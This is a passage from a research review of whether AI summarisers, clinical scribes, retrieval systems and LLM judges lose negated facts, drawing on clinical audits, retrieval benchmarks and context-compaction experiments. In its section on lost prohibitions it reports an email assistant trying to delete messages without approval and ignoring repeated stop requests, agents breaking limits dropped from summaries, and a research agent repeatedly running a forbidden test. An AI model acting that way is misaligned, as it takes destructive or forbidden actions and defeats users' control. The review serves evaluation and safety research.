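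All the authors worked for Tortus AI when they wrote the paper, and one was its chief executive. The authors disclose their employment but declare no competing interests. The first two experiments used prompts from the company's product. The doctors who marked the errors were volunteers, paid £5 a note, but Tortus's senior clinicians decided the final labels. An independent repeat would be valuable because a company that sells note-writing software has an interest in low error counts.

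### Which way the errors ran

The "56 negations" are cases where the note denied something the patient had affirmed, not cases where it lost a denial. Asgari and colleagues used the label when "the model output negates a clinically relevant fact". In one of their examples, a patient reported tiredness and feeling hot, but the note read "No other significant symptoms." In another, the note stated that a patient had never been in hospital, although she had attended because of a peanut allergy.

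These errors turned affirmed facts into denials, so they count against the idea that models mainly lose denials. The team considered them the most concerning kind of hallucination.

Changes from a negative statement to a positive one had no category of their own. If a note had turned "not allergic to penicillin" into "allergic to penicillin", the doctors would probably have called it a fabrication, but the paper doesn't count positive and negative statements separately among the 82 fabrications. Some were invented denials, such as a note that recorded no stiffness in the joints when the consultation had covered only the neck.

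The omissions include patients' denials. In one consultation the patient said "No allergies at all", and the doctors counted its absence from the note as a major omission. Four of the nine omissions printed as examples were denials, including one from a patient with a dry cough who had not coughed up blood. The team chose the examples to illustrate its categories, so they don't show how often notes omit denials, but they do confirm that pertinent negatives go missing and that doctors notice.

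### Why the counts don't give a recall asymmetry

To calculate a recall asymmetry, we would need to know how many of the omitted facts were denials and how many denials the transcripts contained. Asgari and colleagues report neither. The second number matters as much as the first, as an invented case shows. Suppose a model omits 100 facts, of which 40 are denials:

| Facts in the source | Denials omitted | Affirmed facts omitted | Recall asymmetry for omissions |
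|---|---|---|---|
| 200 denials, 800 affirmed | 40 of 200 (20%) | 60 of 800 (7.5%) | +12.5 points |
| 800 denials, 200 affirmed | 40 of 800 (5%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | −25 points |

The same 40 lost denials could mean that the model is bad at keeping denials or unusually good at it, depending on how many denials there were in total. Real consultations could fall anywhere between these cases, because doctors ask many screening questions whose answer is usually "no".

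A fair comparison would also have to count each fact once instead of counting sentences. The patient without allergies answered the doctor's question with "Nothing", repeated it, and then said "No allergies at all". If a summary dropped that one fact, the omission could count several times, while losing an affirmed fact such as "I smoke about two packs of cigarettes per day" would count once because it takes one sentence.

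The 56 false denials show that affirmed facts do get reversed, but there is no matching count for denied facts, so we can't compare how often each kind is reversed.

### Asking for the negations

Two of the prompt experiments come close to testing a remedy. In Experiment 8, the prompt's style rules included the line "Include ALL important negations in the relevant sections", with "the patient has no fever" as an example. The earlier prompt, used in Experiment 3, did not have that line. The prompt changed in a similar way between Experiments 6 and 11, in which the model filled in a structured form for an electronic record.

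| Experiment | Prompt asked for negations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3: free-text note | No | 24 | 114 |
| 8: free-text note | Yes | 10 | 74 |
| 6: structured form | No | 61 | 130 |
| 11: structured form | Yes | 0 | 54 |

Major omissions fell by 58% in the first pair and disappeared in the second. Major hallucinations also fell from four to one in the first pair, and total hallucinations fell from four to three in the second.

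We can't tell whether the line about negations reduced omissions in Experiment 8, because the prompt changed in several other ways. Although Asgari and colleagues aimed to alter one thing at a time, the prompt also had a new template and new instructions to be "highly detailed", preserve quantities and always record whether the patient had drug allergies. The sentence about negations also included a request for "all positive findings". Any of these changes could have reduced omissions, and the results don't show whether the extra facts in the notes were denials. The structured-form experiments changed the descriptions of the fields as well as the style rules.

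Longer notes might explain part of the improvement. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* found that longer notes had fewer omissions, although differences between models explained most of that pattern. A prompt that asks for more detail could keep more denials simply because it keeps more of everything. That would still help the patient, but it would not reduce the recall asymmetry.

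The team also revised its prompts on the same consultations it used to test them, so some of the gain may not carry over to new consultations. Still, a line asking for negations is easy to add, and it looks more promising here than the general warnings that Barreto and Jana tried on true/false questions, because it names something the note should contain, while their warnings only told the model to be careful. Testing it would mean comparing notes written with and without that one line, and counting denials and affirmations separately. The test would also need to count invented denials, because a model told to list negations might add some that nobody discussed.

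In Experiment 5, the notes got worse when the model first broke the transcript down into a list of short facts and then wrote the note from that list. Compared with Experiment 3, major omissions rose from 24 to 47, minor omissions from 114 to 188, and major hallucinations from 4 to 25. The extra step adds another point at which a denial can be lost, because a fact left off the list is unlikely to reach the note. This doesn't explain the extra hallucinations, and the team didn't establish their cause. Lists of facts may still be useful for checking a finished note, which is a different task.

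The clinicians' notes in Experiment 17 had fewer omissions than the model's notes in Experiment 8 but slightly more major hallucinations. Fox and colleagues audited 53 doctor-written notes from the same collection of mock consultations and found material discrepancies with the transcript in all of them. Missing facts made up 56% of discrepancies of all grades. Doctors may therefore drop some denials too, so a test of a model should include doctor-written notes for comparison.

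### More recent clinical evaluations

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), an audit of commercial scribes, also looked for polarity errors. A model searched the 565 notes for places where the note recorded a denial instead of a reported symptom, or the reverse. A panel of AI reviewers upheld 24 of the 167 candidates it received. The paper doesn't split those 24 by direction.

A patient reported inflamed knees and the doctor found swelling and redness, but the note recorded that the patient had denied both. The note from a chest pain consultation contained the opposite error. It recorded a definite aspirin allergy, although the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible. That error could keep someone having a heart attack from getting an emergency drug. A third note didn't mention allergies, even though the patient had answered the doctor's question about them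 and the doctor was prescribing a drug.

The audit's counts depend heavily on how strict the reviewers were. One model upheld 9.3% of a sample of all error types when told to reject a candidate if it reasonably could, and 79.0% of the same sample under lenient instructions. The strict standard also favours errors that a reviewer can check against the transcript. Under that standard, 14.4% of the polarity candidates were upheld but only 6.1% of the omission candidates, because a reviewer has to judge whether a missing fact belonged in the note. This would make reversals look more common relative to omissions than they are. Fox and colleagues build evaluation tools commercially but used none of their own products in the audit.

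Smaller studies add individual cases. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* lists one summary that reported a dizzy patient's negative examination as positive, another that described a patient who had never smoked as a former smoker, and a third that reported an abnormal scan as normal. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, 46 of 2,160 recorded items were wrong, and one of them recorded a prawn allergy as "nil known". These cases show that reversals happen in both directions, but there are far too few to compare how often each occurs.

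Most evaluations could not have detected a difference in how summaries handle negated and affirmed facts, because their error categories do not separate the two. In *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters* (Deschepper, 2026), 31 clinicians assessed summaries of 30 Dutch discharge letters. Missing information was the most common error, but a missing denial and a missing diagnosis received the same label. The rating form in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* covered accidental omissions, accidental inclusions, hallucinations and bias. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on a system in live use and reported missing or confusing information more often than hallucinations.

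Omissions remain common in late 2026. In *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians reviewed summaries for 25 hospital admissions and confirmed an average of 5.6 meaningful omissions per summary, counting any that at least one of them accepted. An automatic detector had picked the possible omissions for them to review, after being trained on which sentences clinicians tend to include in their own summaries. If clinicians habitually leave out a certain denial, such a detector may learn to ignore it, so some pertinent negatives could be missing from the count.

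Few studies count polarity errors, and many don't analyse failures at all. Bednarczyk (2026), in *Advancing Knowledge in Evaluating the Clinical Impact of Large Language Models*, reviewed 32 studies of clinical summarisation and found that only half analysed failures, with widely varying definitions. An earlier review by Bednarczyk, Reichenpfader and colleagues, *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models*, found failure analyses in just six of 30 studies. Of those 30, 17 summarised radiology reports, which contain many statements that a finding is absent. Researchers who still have the reports and summaries could, without running a new experiment, count how many of these statements were dropped or reversed.

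### Legal, scientific and news text

Outside medicine, no one appears to have measured whether summaries keep negated facts as well as affirmed ones. *Gavel* (2026) evaluates summaries of court cases against a checklist of 26 kinds of content. The checklist groups facts by subject, so an item about a settlement, for example, would cover both "the company paid damages" and "the company did not admit fault". A score for that item wouldn't show which of the two a model tends to lose.

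*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared 4,900 summaries from ten models with the original texts, looking for conclusions broader than the evidence allowed. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times higher in model-written than in human-written summaries. Newer models tended to do worse, and asking for accuracy did not solve the problem.

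A limit on a conclusion often implies a negated fact. If a trial included only adults, readers can infer from "the drug works in adults" that nobody has tested it on children, but they can't infer this from "the drug works". A summariser that drops such limits might also drop an explicit "we did not test children". But many limits contain no negation, and the study did not compare limits with other details of similar length, so it can't show that negation caused the omissions.

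Trials that find no benefit would be a more direct test, because their main result is a negated fact. *Caught in the Web of Words* (2025) used abstracts with and without "spin", wording that makes a treatment look better than its results justify. Models turned each abstract into a plain-language summary, and the researchers compared how favourable the treatment appeared in the two versions. This measures the overall impression, so it doesn't show whether the summaries kept statements such as "no significant difference".

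*Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026) scored 1,800 summaries of clinical trials by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using a model that classifies whether one text supports or contradicts another. This method can detect a reversal, such as a summary that says "the drug reduced deaths" when the trial found it did not. But leaving the result out creates no contradiction, so a summary that describes the drug, the patients and the dose correctly but never mentions that deaths did not fall could still score well.

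## How could a lost negation change a decision?

A lost negation can change a decision when the decision depends on it and nobody checks the original text. A few cases are on record, including a search engine that presented a list of things not to do during a seizure as advice to follow, and an email assistant that tried to clear out an inbox after losing an instruction to wait for approval. Experiments have also measured how often assistants break a rule after a summary drops it. No published case seems to document a patient being injured because an AI system lost a denial, and that risk is only inferred from these results.

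Suppose a hospital's AI assistant searches a patient's records, summarizes what it finds, keeps notes between sessions and recommends an antibiotic. All four steps have to preserve the meaning of the line "not allergic to penicillin".

### Searching the records

Search systems often start with an embedding model, which turns each document into a list of numbers in advance. The model does the same with the query, and the system returns the documents whose numbers are closest to the query's. This is fast, but two documents that differ only by a "not" get nearly identical numbers.

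*NevIR* (Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme, 2023) measured the effect using 2,556 pairs of documents that differed in a negation and little else. In one pair, the first document said that steel had replaced nickel in coins except in the United States and Canada, and the second said that steel had replaced it there too. Paid workers wrote two queries for each pair, one that only the first document could answer and one that only the second could. A model passed a pair if it ranked the right document first for both queries, so random guessing would pass 25% of pairs.

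No embedding model passed more than 12% of the pairs. The scores were below chance because the models usually ranked the same document first for both queries, which always fails the pair. Three people each tried ten pairs and made no mistakes.

Two years later, van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, repeated the test and added newer models:

| Kind of search model | Best model from the 2023 study | Best model added in 2025 |
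|---|---|---|
| Embedding model | 11.1% | 39.0% |
| Model that reads the query and a document together | 50.6% | 65.2% |
| Language model that sorts a list of documents | Not tested | 77.3% |

The best result came from o3-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model. But language models are too slow to read a whole archive, so they usually reorder a short list from a faster search. If the patient's note isn't on that list, reordering can't add it. OpenAI's larger embedding model, which could produce such a list, scored 22.6%.

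Embedding models still have this weakness. In *Coverage Under Contradiction*, Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a language model edit documents to support the opposite of an original claim, which gave them 63,372 pairs. Where the edit changed less than 2% of the document, two recent embedding models scored the original above its opposite 58% and 56% of the time. This is close to chance, so their scores carried almost no information about which side a document took. That isn't a mistake here, because both documents were about the topic of the query. Keyword search scored the original higher 84% of the time, so it tended to push the contradicting version down the list.

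The wording of the negation matters too. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues, 2025) sorts some of the NevIR pairs by type and reports that models did better with "not" than with prefixes such as "un-" or words such as "refuse". Clinical notes often use words like "refuse" to express negation, as in "patient denies any allergies". The researchers also generated two new sets of about 1,500 items each and tested 20 models. Words such as "besides" were the hardest, so a search for "any antibiotic besides penicillin" could go wrong. However, people scored only about 66% on these sets, so some of the models' errors probably come from unclear items.

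Training can help a model handle negation, but it can also make the model worse at ordinary searches. When Petcu and colleagues trained one embedding model on NevIR, it passed 12% of pairs after one round of training and 52% after twenty. Over the same period, its score on ordinary searches fell from 0.35 to 0.06, on a scale where 1 means the right document always came first.

A filter may be an easier remedy. In *Negation is Not Semantic* (2026), a system that searched for biomedical papers contradicting a claim scored 0.109 without a filter and 0.766 with a rule-based filter for negation. But the filter has to keep negated mentions, because medical software that discards them would hide "not allergic to penicillin" from the assistant.

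If a doctor asks "Is she allergic to penicillin?", a search that ignores the word "not" will still find the note, because it is relevant whether the answer is yes or no. The risk is greater with a question like "Which patients on this ward are not allergic to penicillin?", because the search may return patients who are allergic. A doctor who sees only a list of names would have to open the patients' records to notice the mistake. If the search leaves out a document, the doctor will have no sign that it is missing.

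In the seizure case, Google Search found the right web page but dropped the negation when quoting it. Weller and colleagues reproduce a screenshot in which Google answers a question about what to do after a seizure with "Hold the person down" and "Put something in the person's mouth". The University of Utah page had listed these as things *not* to do. A careful reader could have caught the mistake by following the link directly below the answer, but someone helping a person during a seizure might not have clicked it. Weller and colleagues don't report that anyone followed the advice.

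### Condensing the same record ten times

The assistant then summarizes what it found and rewrites the summary each time the record grows. Studies of clinical summaries don't give separate loss rates for denials, so suppose each rewrite loses 1% of the remaining affirmed facts and 2% of the remaining negated ones.

**Share lost after n rewritings = 1 − (1 − loss rate)ⁿ**

After ten rewritings, 9.6% of the affirmed facts (1 − 0.99¹⁰) and 18.3% of the negated facts (1 − 0.98¹⁰) are gone. The gap in recall has grown from 1 percentage point, which is too small to notice in one summary, to 8.7 points, or about one negated fact in eleven.

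The formula assumes that facts have the same chance of being lost at every rewriting, whatever happened before, and that a lost fact never comes back. This fails if some facts are less likely to be lost than others. Suppose half of the denials sit under a heading that every summary keeps, and the other half have a 4% chance of loss each time. The first rewriting still loses 2% overall, but ten rewritings lose 16.8% instead of 18.3%, because the denials under the heading make up a growing share of those that remain.

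An estimate that assumes a constant rate of loss also fails if later summaries lose a larger share of the facts. Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, scattered 20 project decisions through a long conversation, such as a limit of seven retries instead of the usual three. They had a model summarise the conversation, continue working, and summarise again. On average, 91% of the decisions were intact after one summary, 62% after two and 46% after three. A constant loss of 9% per summary would have left 75% after three. The second summary damaged or dropped about a third of the decisions that had survived the first.

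Coding assistants show the opposite pattern. When an assistant's history no longer fits in its context window, the software replaces it with a summary, which is called compaction. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) counted how many of three rules against cheating were missing from each summary. On average, 0.92 were missing after the first compaction, 1.93 by the tenth and 2.65 by the thirtieth. If every compaction had removed the same share of the remaining rules as the first, about 2.9 would have been missing by the tenth. The models also differed widely. GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries lacked an average of 2.73 rules, while Claude Opus 4.6's lacked only 0.51. Combining such different models slows the average loss, because the summaries that lose rules fastest soon have none left.

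Whether the original is still available matters more than exactly how errors accumulate. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) predicts that errors will grow faster than the number of summaries if each one replaces its source, because an early mistake affects every later summary. If the system can go back to the source, the error rate should stay roughly flat. A nurse who has the original note can notice that a denial is missing from the tenth summary, but comparing it only with the ninth won't reveal a denial that was lost earlier.

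Asking the model directly may reveal that a fact is missing. Zahn and Chana also compressed 2,000 facts about drugs into a summary about a thirty-seventh of the length and asked the model 20 questions. It answered eight correctly, said it didn't have the information for the other twelve, and invented nothing. But someone has to ask, because when the model had lost a project decision, it continued with the usual default without warning.

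### When an assistant loses a prohibition

In February 2026 Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, asked OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, to suggest which emails to archive or delete. In a post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Yue says the request included "don't action until I tell you to". The request had worked on a small test inbox, but the real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and the assistant lost the instruction and then tried to delete emails. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* is also based on Yue's report, so there is one first-hand account and no independent investigation. Compaction can't explain everything, because the assistant carried on after receiving several new messages to stop.

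Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, based an experiment on the incident. They gave gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, the same kind of task and the same instruction to wait. Before compaction, it deleted nothing without approval in 100 sessions. After compaction, it deleted something without approval in 30 of 100 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the instruction.

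The summary kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary omitted the instruction (37%). The sessions came from 20 random starting points, each continued with five different messages, so they provide less evidence than 100 independent trials. Restating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13.

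*The Missing Boundary* (2026) gives clearer evidence that omitting an agent's limits from a summary causes violations. Agents broke their limits in 87% of runs when the summary of their history left the limits out, but in none when the summary kept them, so shortening the history did not itself cause violations.

Losing an instruction such as "Don't delete anything" has a different effect from losing a fact such as "not allergic to penicillin". Without the instruction, the agent still has the task of cleaning up the inbox, whereas a doctor reading a record without the penicillin denial has no similar prompt to choose a particular drug. The inbox results show how one missing line can lead to a harmful action, but they don't show that models lose negated facts more often than affirmed ones.

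The losses that Salle and colleagues measured don't show that negation itself puts an instruction at risk. They took 44 real coding sessions and followed 269 requirements that users had stated before the session was compacted into a summary. The summaries dropped 36.8% of the limits on what the agent should do or touch. They also dropped 35.9% of the instructions about how to work, many of which are affirmative, such as "run the tests first", but only 6.2% of the descriptions of features to build. Salle and colleagues suggest that a summary keeps what the agent needs to continue the task, which would explain the pattern without any special problem with "not". A language model did the labelling, and a second one put the overall loss at 24.5% instead of 19%.

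Facts can also disappear from summaries entirely. Saha (2026), in *Delivery, Not Storage*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5 ten facts about a software project, such as a code for a build freeze, and deleted the file that contained them. The facts were missing from the first summary and from 106 of the 108 later summaries produced by repeated compaction. The test covered one long session with a small model and didn't compare affirmed facts with negated ones.

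An agent can break a prohibition that is still in its instructions. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes a research agent whose instruction file listed 100 rounds of training as the cause of a known fault and prohibited testing that setting again. The agent still tested it at least six times. A supervisor who found the rule in the file would have had no reason to suspect a problem, and could have discovered the tests only by reading the agent's log of actions.

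### The most frequent loss may not be the worst

In the last step, the assistant makes a recommendation. The effect of a lost negation here depends on what the negated statement was preventing and who checks the recommendation.

If the summary omits "not allergic to penicillin", the doctor may ask the patient again or choose another antibiotic. The usual result is a delay or a second-best drug, though that can be serious if the patient is very ill and can't answer. If the summary instead says "allergic to penicillin", the effect is similar but the error is harder to notice, because the doctor sees a definite warning and has less reason to ask.

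If a summary of a patient's record omits "must not be given penicillin", the doctor may prescribe it. A pharmacist could stop the prescription, but only by checking the original record, because the summary doesn't include the warning.

When a summary drops an exception from a contract, the error can go unnoticed for much longer. Suppose an insurance policy covers water damage "except from floods" and the summary leaves out the exception. The customer has no reason to check the policy until there is a flood. The insurer then refuses the claim because the contract still excludes flood damage.

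The figures in this table are invented, with harm measured in arbitrary points:

| Lost statement | Losses per 1,000 documents | Share nobody catches in time | Harm per uncaught loss | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Not allergic to penicillin" | 40 | 50% | 1 | 20 |
| "Except from floods" | 15 | 80% | 5 | 60 |
| "Must not be given penicillin" | 5 | 20% | 100 | 100 |

The order by harm is the reverse of the order by frequency. Halving the losses of "not allergic" would prevent 20 losses and reduce harm by 10 points, while halving the losses of "must not be given" would prevent two or three and reduce harm by 50. The order by harm also depends on how many errors people catch later. If the pharmacist caught 95% of the dangerous prescriptions instead of 80%, the harm from them would drop from 100 points to 25, and the insurance exception would then cause the most harm.

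Recall asymmetry doesn't measure harm either. "Allergic to latex" is an affirmed fact, and losing it could hurt the patient far more than losing the penicillin denial. A hospital could reasonably accept a system that drops more denials than affirmations if the system almost never drops a real allergy.

### Fields marked present, absent or unknown

One safeguard is to store the most important facts in separate fields instead of prose. The record could have a field for each allergy, with three possible values. For the patient in the note, latex would be "present", penicillin "absent" and aspirin, which the note doesn't mention, "unknown". Software would then copy these values from one step to the next, so no model would have to restate a negation.

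Every field should start as "unknown" and change only when a statement supports the change, so that missing information is never recorded as a denial.

No published study seems to have tested whether three-valued fields preserve denials better than prose does. The closest evidence concerns instructions. Wang and colleagues had a small model copy any constraint from each user message into a separate list, which the software attached to every summary. In their three test settings, ordinary summaries kept 1% to 12% of the constraints on average, while the list kept 90% to 95%. When a follow-up question offered one action that obeyed the constraint and one that broke it, the share of correct choices rose from about 54% with ordinary summaries, close to guessing, to between 93% and 96% with the list.

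Even when the prompt told it to preserve constraints, the summariser kept fewer than 40% of them in the hardest setting, compared with 90% for the list. This supports keeping important statements separate, but because the list held sentences, the result doesn't show whether a model would fill in "absent" and "unknown" correctly.

A structured form may not help on its own. In experiments by Asgari and colleagues, the structured form had more major omissions than free text until the team rewrote its instructions.

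The assistant also has to see the fields when it makes the recommendation. In one of Saha's tests, an agent never looked at four relevant notes in a store in 114 turns, although it had tools for reading them and instructions to use them. In another, the software automatically inserted ten facts after each compaction, and they arrived intact all 138 times. These results suggest putting the allergy fields into the hospital assistant's prompt whenever it considers a drug.

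Zahn and Chana stored facts under exact labels and retrieved all of them when the question used standard wording, but the search found nothing for 20% of awkwardly worded questions. A failed search has to return "unknown" rather than "absent", and an error that a person can see is better still.

Fields also preserve mistakes. If a model misreads the note and marks penicillin as "present", every later step will copy the error, and it will look more official than a sentence in a summary. Storing the original sentence next to the value lets a doctor or pharmacist check one against the other.

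Some negations don't fit these three values. The instruction "Don't delete anything until I say so" is either in force or lifted, and its field would also have to record who can lift it. "Except from floods" only makes sense next to the promise it limits, so the safest field for an exception like that would probably hold the whole clause word for word.

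## Can automatic checks catch a lost negation?

Automatic checks catch some lost negations, but not reliably enough to be trusted without testing. Scores that count shared words barely change when a "not" disappears. A language model used as a grader is much better at spotting a wrong statement than a missing one, but only if it can see the source text. The best method in a 2026 study flagged a little over a third of the clinical notes that lacked a fact. No published study seems to have checked whether graders overlook missing denials more often than missing affirmations.

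### Counting shared words

Researchers have long scored summaries with ROUGE, which compares a summary with a reference text, usually one that a person wrote. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formulas. The simplest version is:

**ROUGE-1 = reference words that also appear in the summary ÷ all words in the reference**

ROUGE-2 does the same with pairs of neighbouring words. For example, the reference "The patient is not allergic to penicillin" has seven words and six pairs.

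| Summary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|
| "The patient is allergic to penicillin" | 6/7 = 0.86 | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| "She has no penicillin allergy" | 1/7 = 0.14 | 0/6 = 0 |

The first summary reverses the fact, yet it scores six times as high on ROUGE-1 as the correct second summary. With a 200-word reference, dropping a "not" from the summary would lower ROUGE-1 by only half a percentage point.

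The score also treats adding a negation differently from dropping one. If the reference reads "The patient is allergic to penicillin" and the summary adds a "not", all six reference words still appear, so ROUGE-1 gives the maximum score of 1.0. Dropping a "not" that was in the reference does lower the score. A variant that also penalises surplus words gives 0.92 for both errors, so it treats them equally but is no more useful.

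In *Towards Neural Similarity Evaluators* (2019), Kané, Kocyigit and colleagues wrote that one of the main faults of ROUGE and its translation counterpart, BLEU, is that they give high scores to texts with opposite meanings. METEOR, another translation score, penalizes a missing "not" only slightly, which *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore* (2021) attributes to the lower weight METEOR gives grammatical words.

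Newer scores use a language model to compare meanings instead of words, but they still have some of the same problem. In *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023) give an example in which one of these scores, BLEURT-20, rated a negated paraphrase of the reference at 0.67. They trained a small version of BLEURT on sentence pairs, with a target of 0 for negated versions and 1 for faithful paraphrases. On a benchmark that measures how strongly a score reacts to different errors, their version scored 0.93 for negation, compared with 0.15 for BLEURT-20.

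A score can also change when adding "not" leaves the meaning the same. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) used negations to reword summaries while keeping them logically equivalent, much as "the scan was normal" might become "the scan was not abnormal". Some scores changed anyway, and one, AlignScore, dropped sharply on legal texts.

### One "not" in 1,950 texts

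The usual alternative is an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output. The judge must itself understand negation. In *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models*, Seo, Moon and Lim (2025) tested whether small open models do.

The researchers started with texts labelled as true or hallucinated in existing benchmarks, and had GPT-4o insert one "not" into each so that the correct label flipped. They had GPT-4o check the results in three more runs and kept the 1,950 of 6,257 pairs that all three runs approved. They then read every pair and corrected 29. For three of the six sets, the table shows how often each model labelled the text correctly before and after the "not" was added. Half of these texts were true, so guessing would score 50%.

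| Model | Question answering | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 48.3% → 49.5% | 61.5% → 49.8% | 47.5% → 46.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 76.5% → 55.3% | 78.3% → 45.0% | 66.0% → 51.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.0% → 52.0% | 70.5% → 51.0% | 59.5% → 51.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 44.3% → 27.8% | 74.3% → 51.5% | 56.3% → 46.8% |

These models weren't simply ignoring the "not". If Llama-3-8B had ignored it, it would have given the same labels as before and scored 23.5% on question answering, because every label it had gotten right was now wrong.

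The models tended to call negated text hallucinated, whether it was true or false. Across the three sets, Mistral-7B correctly flagged 578 of the 600 false negated texts but cleared only 39 of the 600 true ones. Llama-3-8B flagged 422 of the false ones and failed to clear 414 of the true ones, so its flags were almost useless for telling false text from true. Seo and colleagues report that correct "true" verdicts fell by 74.8% after negation. That figure is questionable because their counts for the original texts don't match their own accuracy table. Their counts for the negated texts do match it, and those are enough to show the bias without a comparison to the originals.

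Part of this bias may arise because the researchers made every true negated text by negating a false one. If the question is "What is the capital of Spain?" and the false answer is "Paris is the capital", adding "not" produces a true statement that doesn't answer the question, so a sensible grader might reject it. The grader wouldn't have that reason to reject "Not allergic to penicillin", which answers a question a doctor would ask.

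None of the remedies helped much. Llama-3-8B averaged 50.7% on the three negated sets with two worked examples in the prompt and 50.8% with four. Combining two examples with a request for step-by-step reasoning raised Qwen3-4B from 42.0% to 53.3% but left the other three models almost unchanged. The researchers also tried knowledge editing, which changes a model's weights to store chosen facts. Storing 1,000 negated facts in Llama-3-8B slightly improved its performance on negated text but worsened it on some of the original sets.

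All four models have at most 8 billion parameters, and some scored close to chance even before a "not" was added. They would be a poor choice for grading hospital summaries in late 2026, but nobody appears to have repeated the test on a frontier model. In the nearest evidence, Yoon and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna still overlook many negations in short questions. Grading a text is a different task from answering a question, so these results are a reason to run the test but don't predict its outcome.

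### A judge without the source

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a case in which a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant replied that the passages it had retrieved didn't include this information, although one listed a price of $100 to $300 per square foot. A judge that saw only the reply found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs, but flagged it once it could read the passages.

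The error in that reply is a false "not recorded", which is easy to believe because it sounds cautious. Across a larger collection, three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it, where 0.5 is chance. Using a judge that cost 10 to 17 times as much didn't make up for the missing source. The researchers work for a company, Hosho, but the result is hard to dispute, because a judge can't detect that a summary dropped "not" from a note it wasn't given.

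A human-written summary is a poor substitute for the source. On news articles, a judge given only a correct reference summary did no better than one given neither the summary nor the article. Giving the judge the article improved its precision (the share of flagged errors that were real), but adding the reference summary removed 82% of that improvement.

Kumar and colleagues also tried using a small model as a checker, one that only decides whether one text follows from another. It found errors about as well as an LLM judge in answers that stayed close to their sources, but it scored 0.522 on summaries, barely above chance.

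### An omission leaves nothing to point at

Even with the source in front of it, a judge has more trouble catching omissions than wrong statements, because it has to think of a missing statement before it can notice the absence. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) describes the same difficulty for any reviewer, human or model, and found that a reviewer asked to volunteer missing items can produce many wrong ones. One large model produced 5.46 wrong items per question.

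Fox and colleagues measured the difference in clinical notes. For each consultation, they listed the facts that the transcript established, corrected a note until it matched the list, and then made damaged copies with one change each. They removed a fact in 293 copies and added or altered a statement in the other 202. Of the removals, 150 left no trace of the fact, 86 left a fragment, and 57 left a full restatement elsewhere in the note.

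They tested eight simple judges, which varied in what the prompt told them to check, whether they gave a verdict or a score, and whether they ran once or eight times. The first measure was how often a judge scored the damaged note below the intact one, with ties counted as half, so guessing would get 50%. The judges got 79% to 94% when the damage was an added or altered statement, but only 50% to 63% when it was a missing fact. Two of the eight designs were rerun on a Gemini model instead of a GPT model and showed the same gap.

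A hospital never has the intact copy for comparison, so the second measure was how often a judge flagged a note shown on its own. Two of the judge designs flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with a missing fact, but they also flagged 32% of the intact ones. Another judge's detection rate rose from 13.1% to 25.6% when its prompt included an instruction to report omissions. Its false-alarm rate with that instruction was 12.1%.

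Detection improved when the judge checked for particular facts instead of for anything missing. Fox and colleagues did this in two ways. In the first, a model lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, a second step grades each fact's importance, and a third checks whether each fact is in the note. The second method puts the same procedure into a single prompt, written by an automatic optimiser, and needs a model with room to reason at length.

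| | Ranked below the intact note: wrong statement | Ranked below the intact note: missing fact | Flagged, fact missing | Flagged, note intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best simple judge | 94% | 63% | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Separate steps | 66% | 80% | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Single prompt | 98% | 67% | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The separate steps cost $0.45 a note and show which fact is missing, while the single prompt costs about $0.05 and returns only a score. The separate steps are the worst of the three methods at detecting wrong statements, because a note can contain every fact on the list and still include an invented one. A hospital that used them would need a second judge to catch reversals.

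About a third of the improvement came from the list of facts, and the rest came from the separate verdict on each fact. Averaging those verdicts hides an omission, because one missing fact among about 38 hardly changes the average. In one subset, flagging any note that lacked a critical fact caught 20.6% of the damaged notes, while applying a cut-off to the average caught 7.6% at the same false-alarm rate.

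When the fact was restated elsewhere in the note, the separate steps caught none of the 57 cases and the single prompt caught four. A careful reader could still find most of those facts, so these misses are less worrying than they sound.

Fox and colleagues don't report results separately for affirmed and negated facts, so their results don't show whether a judge is more likely to overlook a missing "not allergic to penicillin" than a missing "allergic to latex". They have released their notes, the removed facts and most of the judges' verdicts, so somebody could find out by labelling the facts, without running a new experiment.

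### Learning what matters from old summaries

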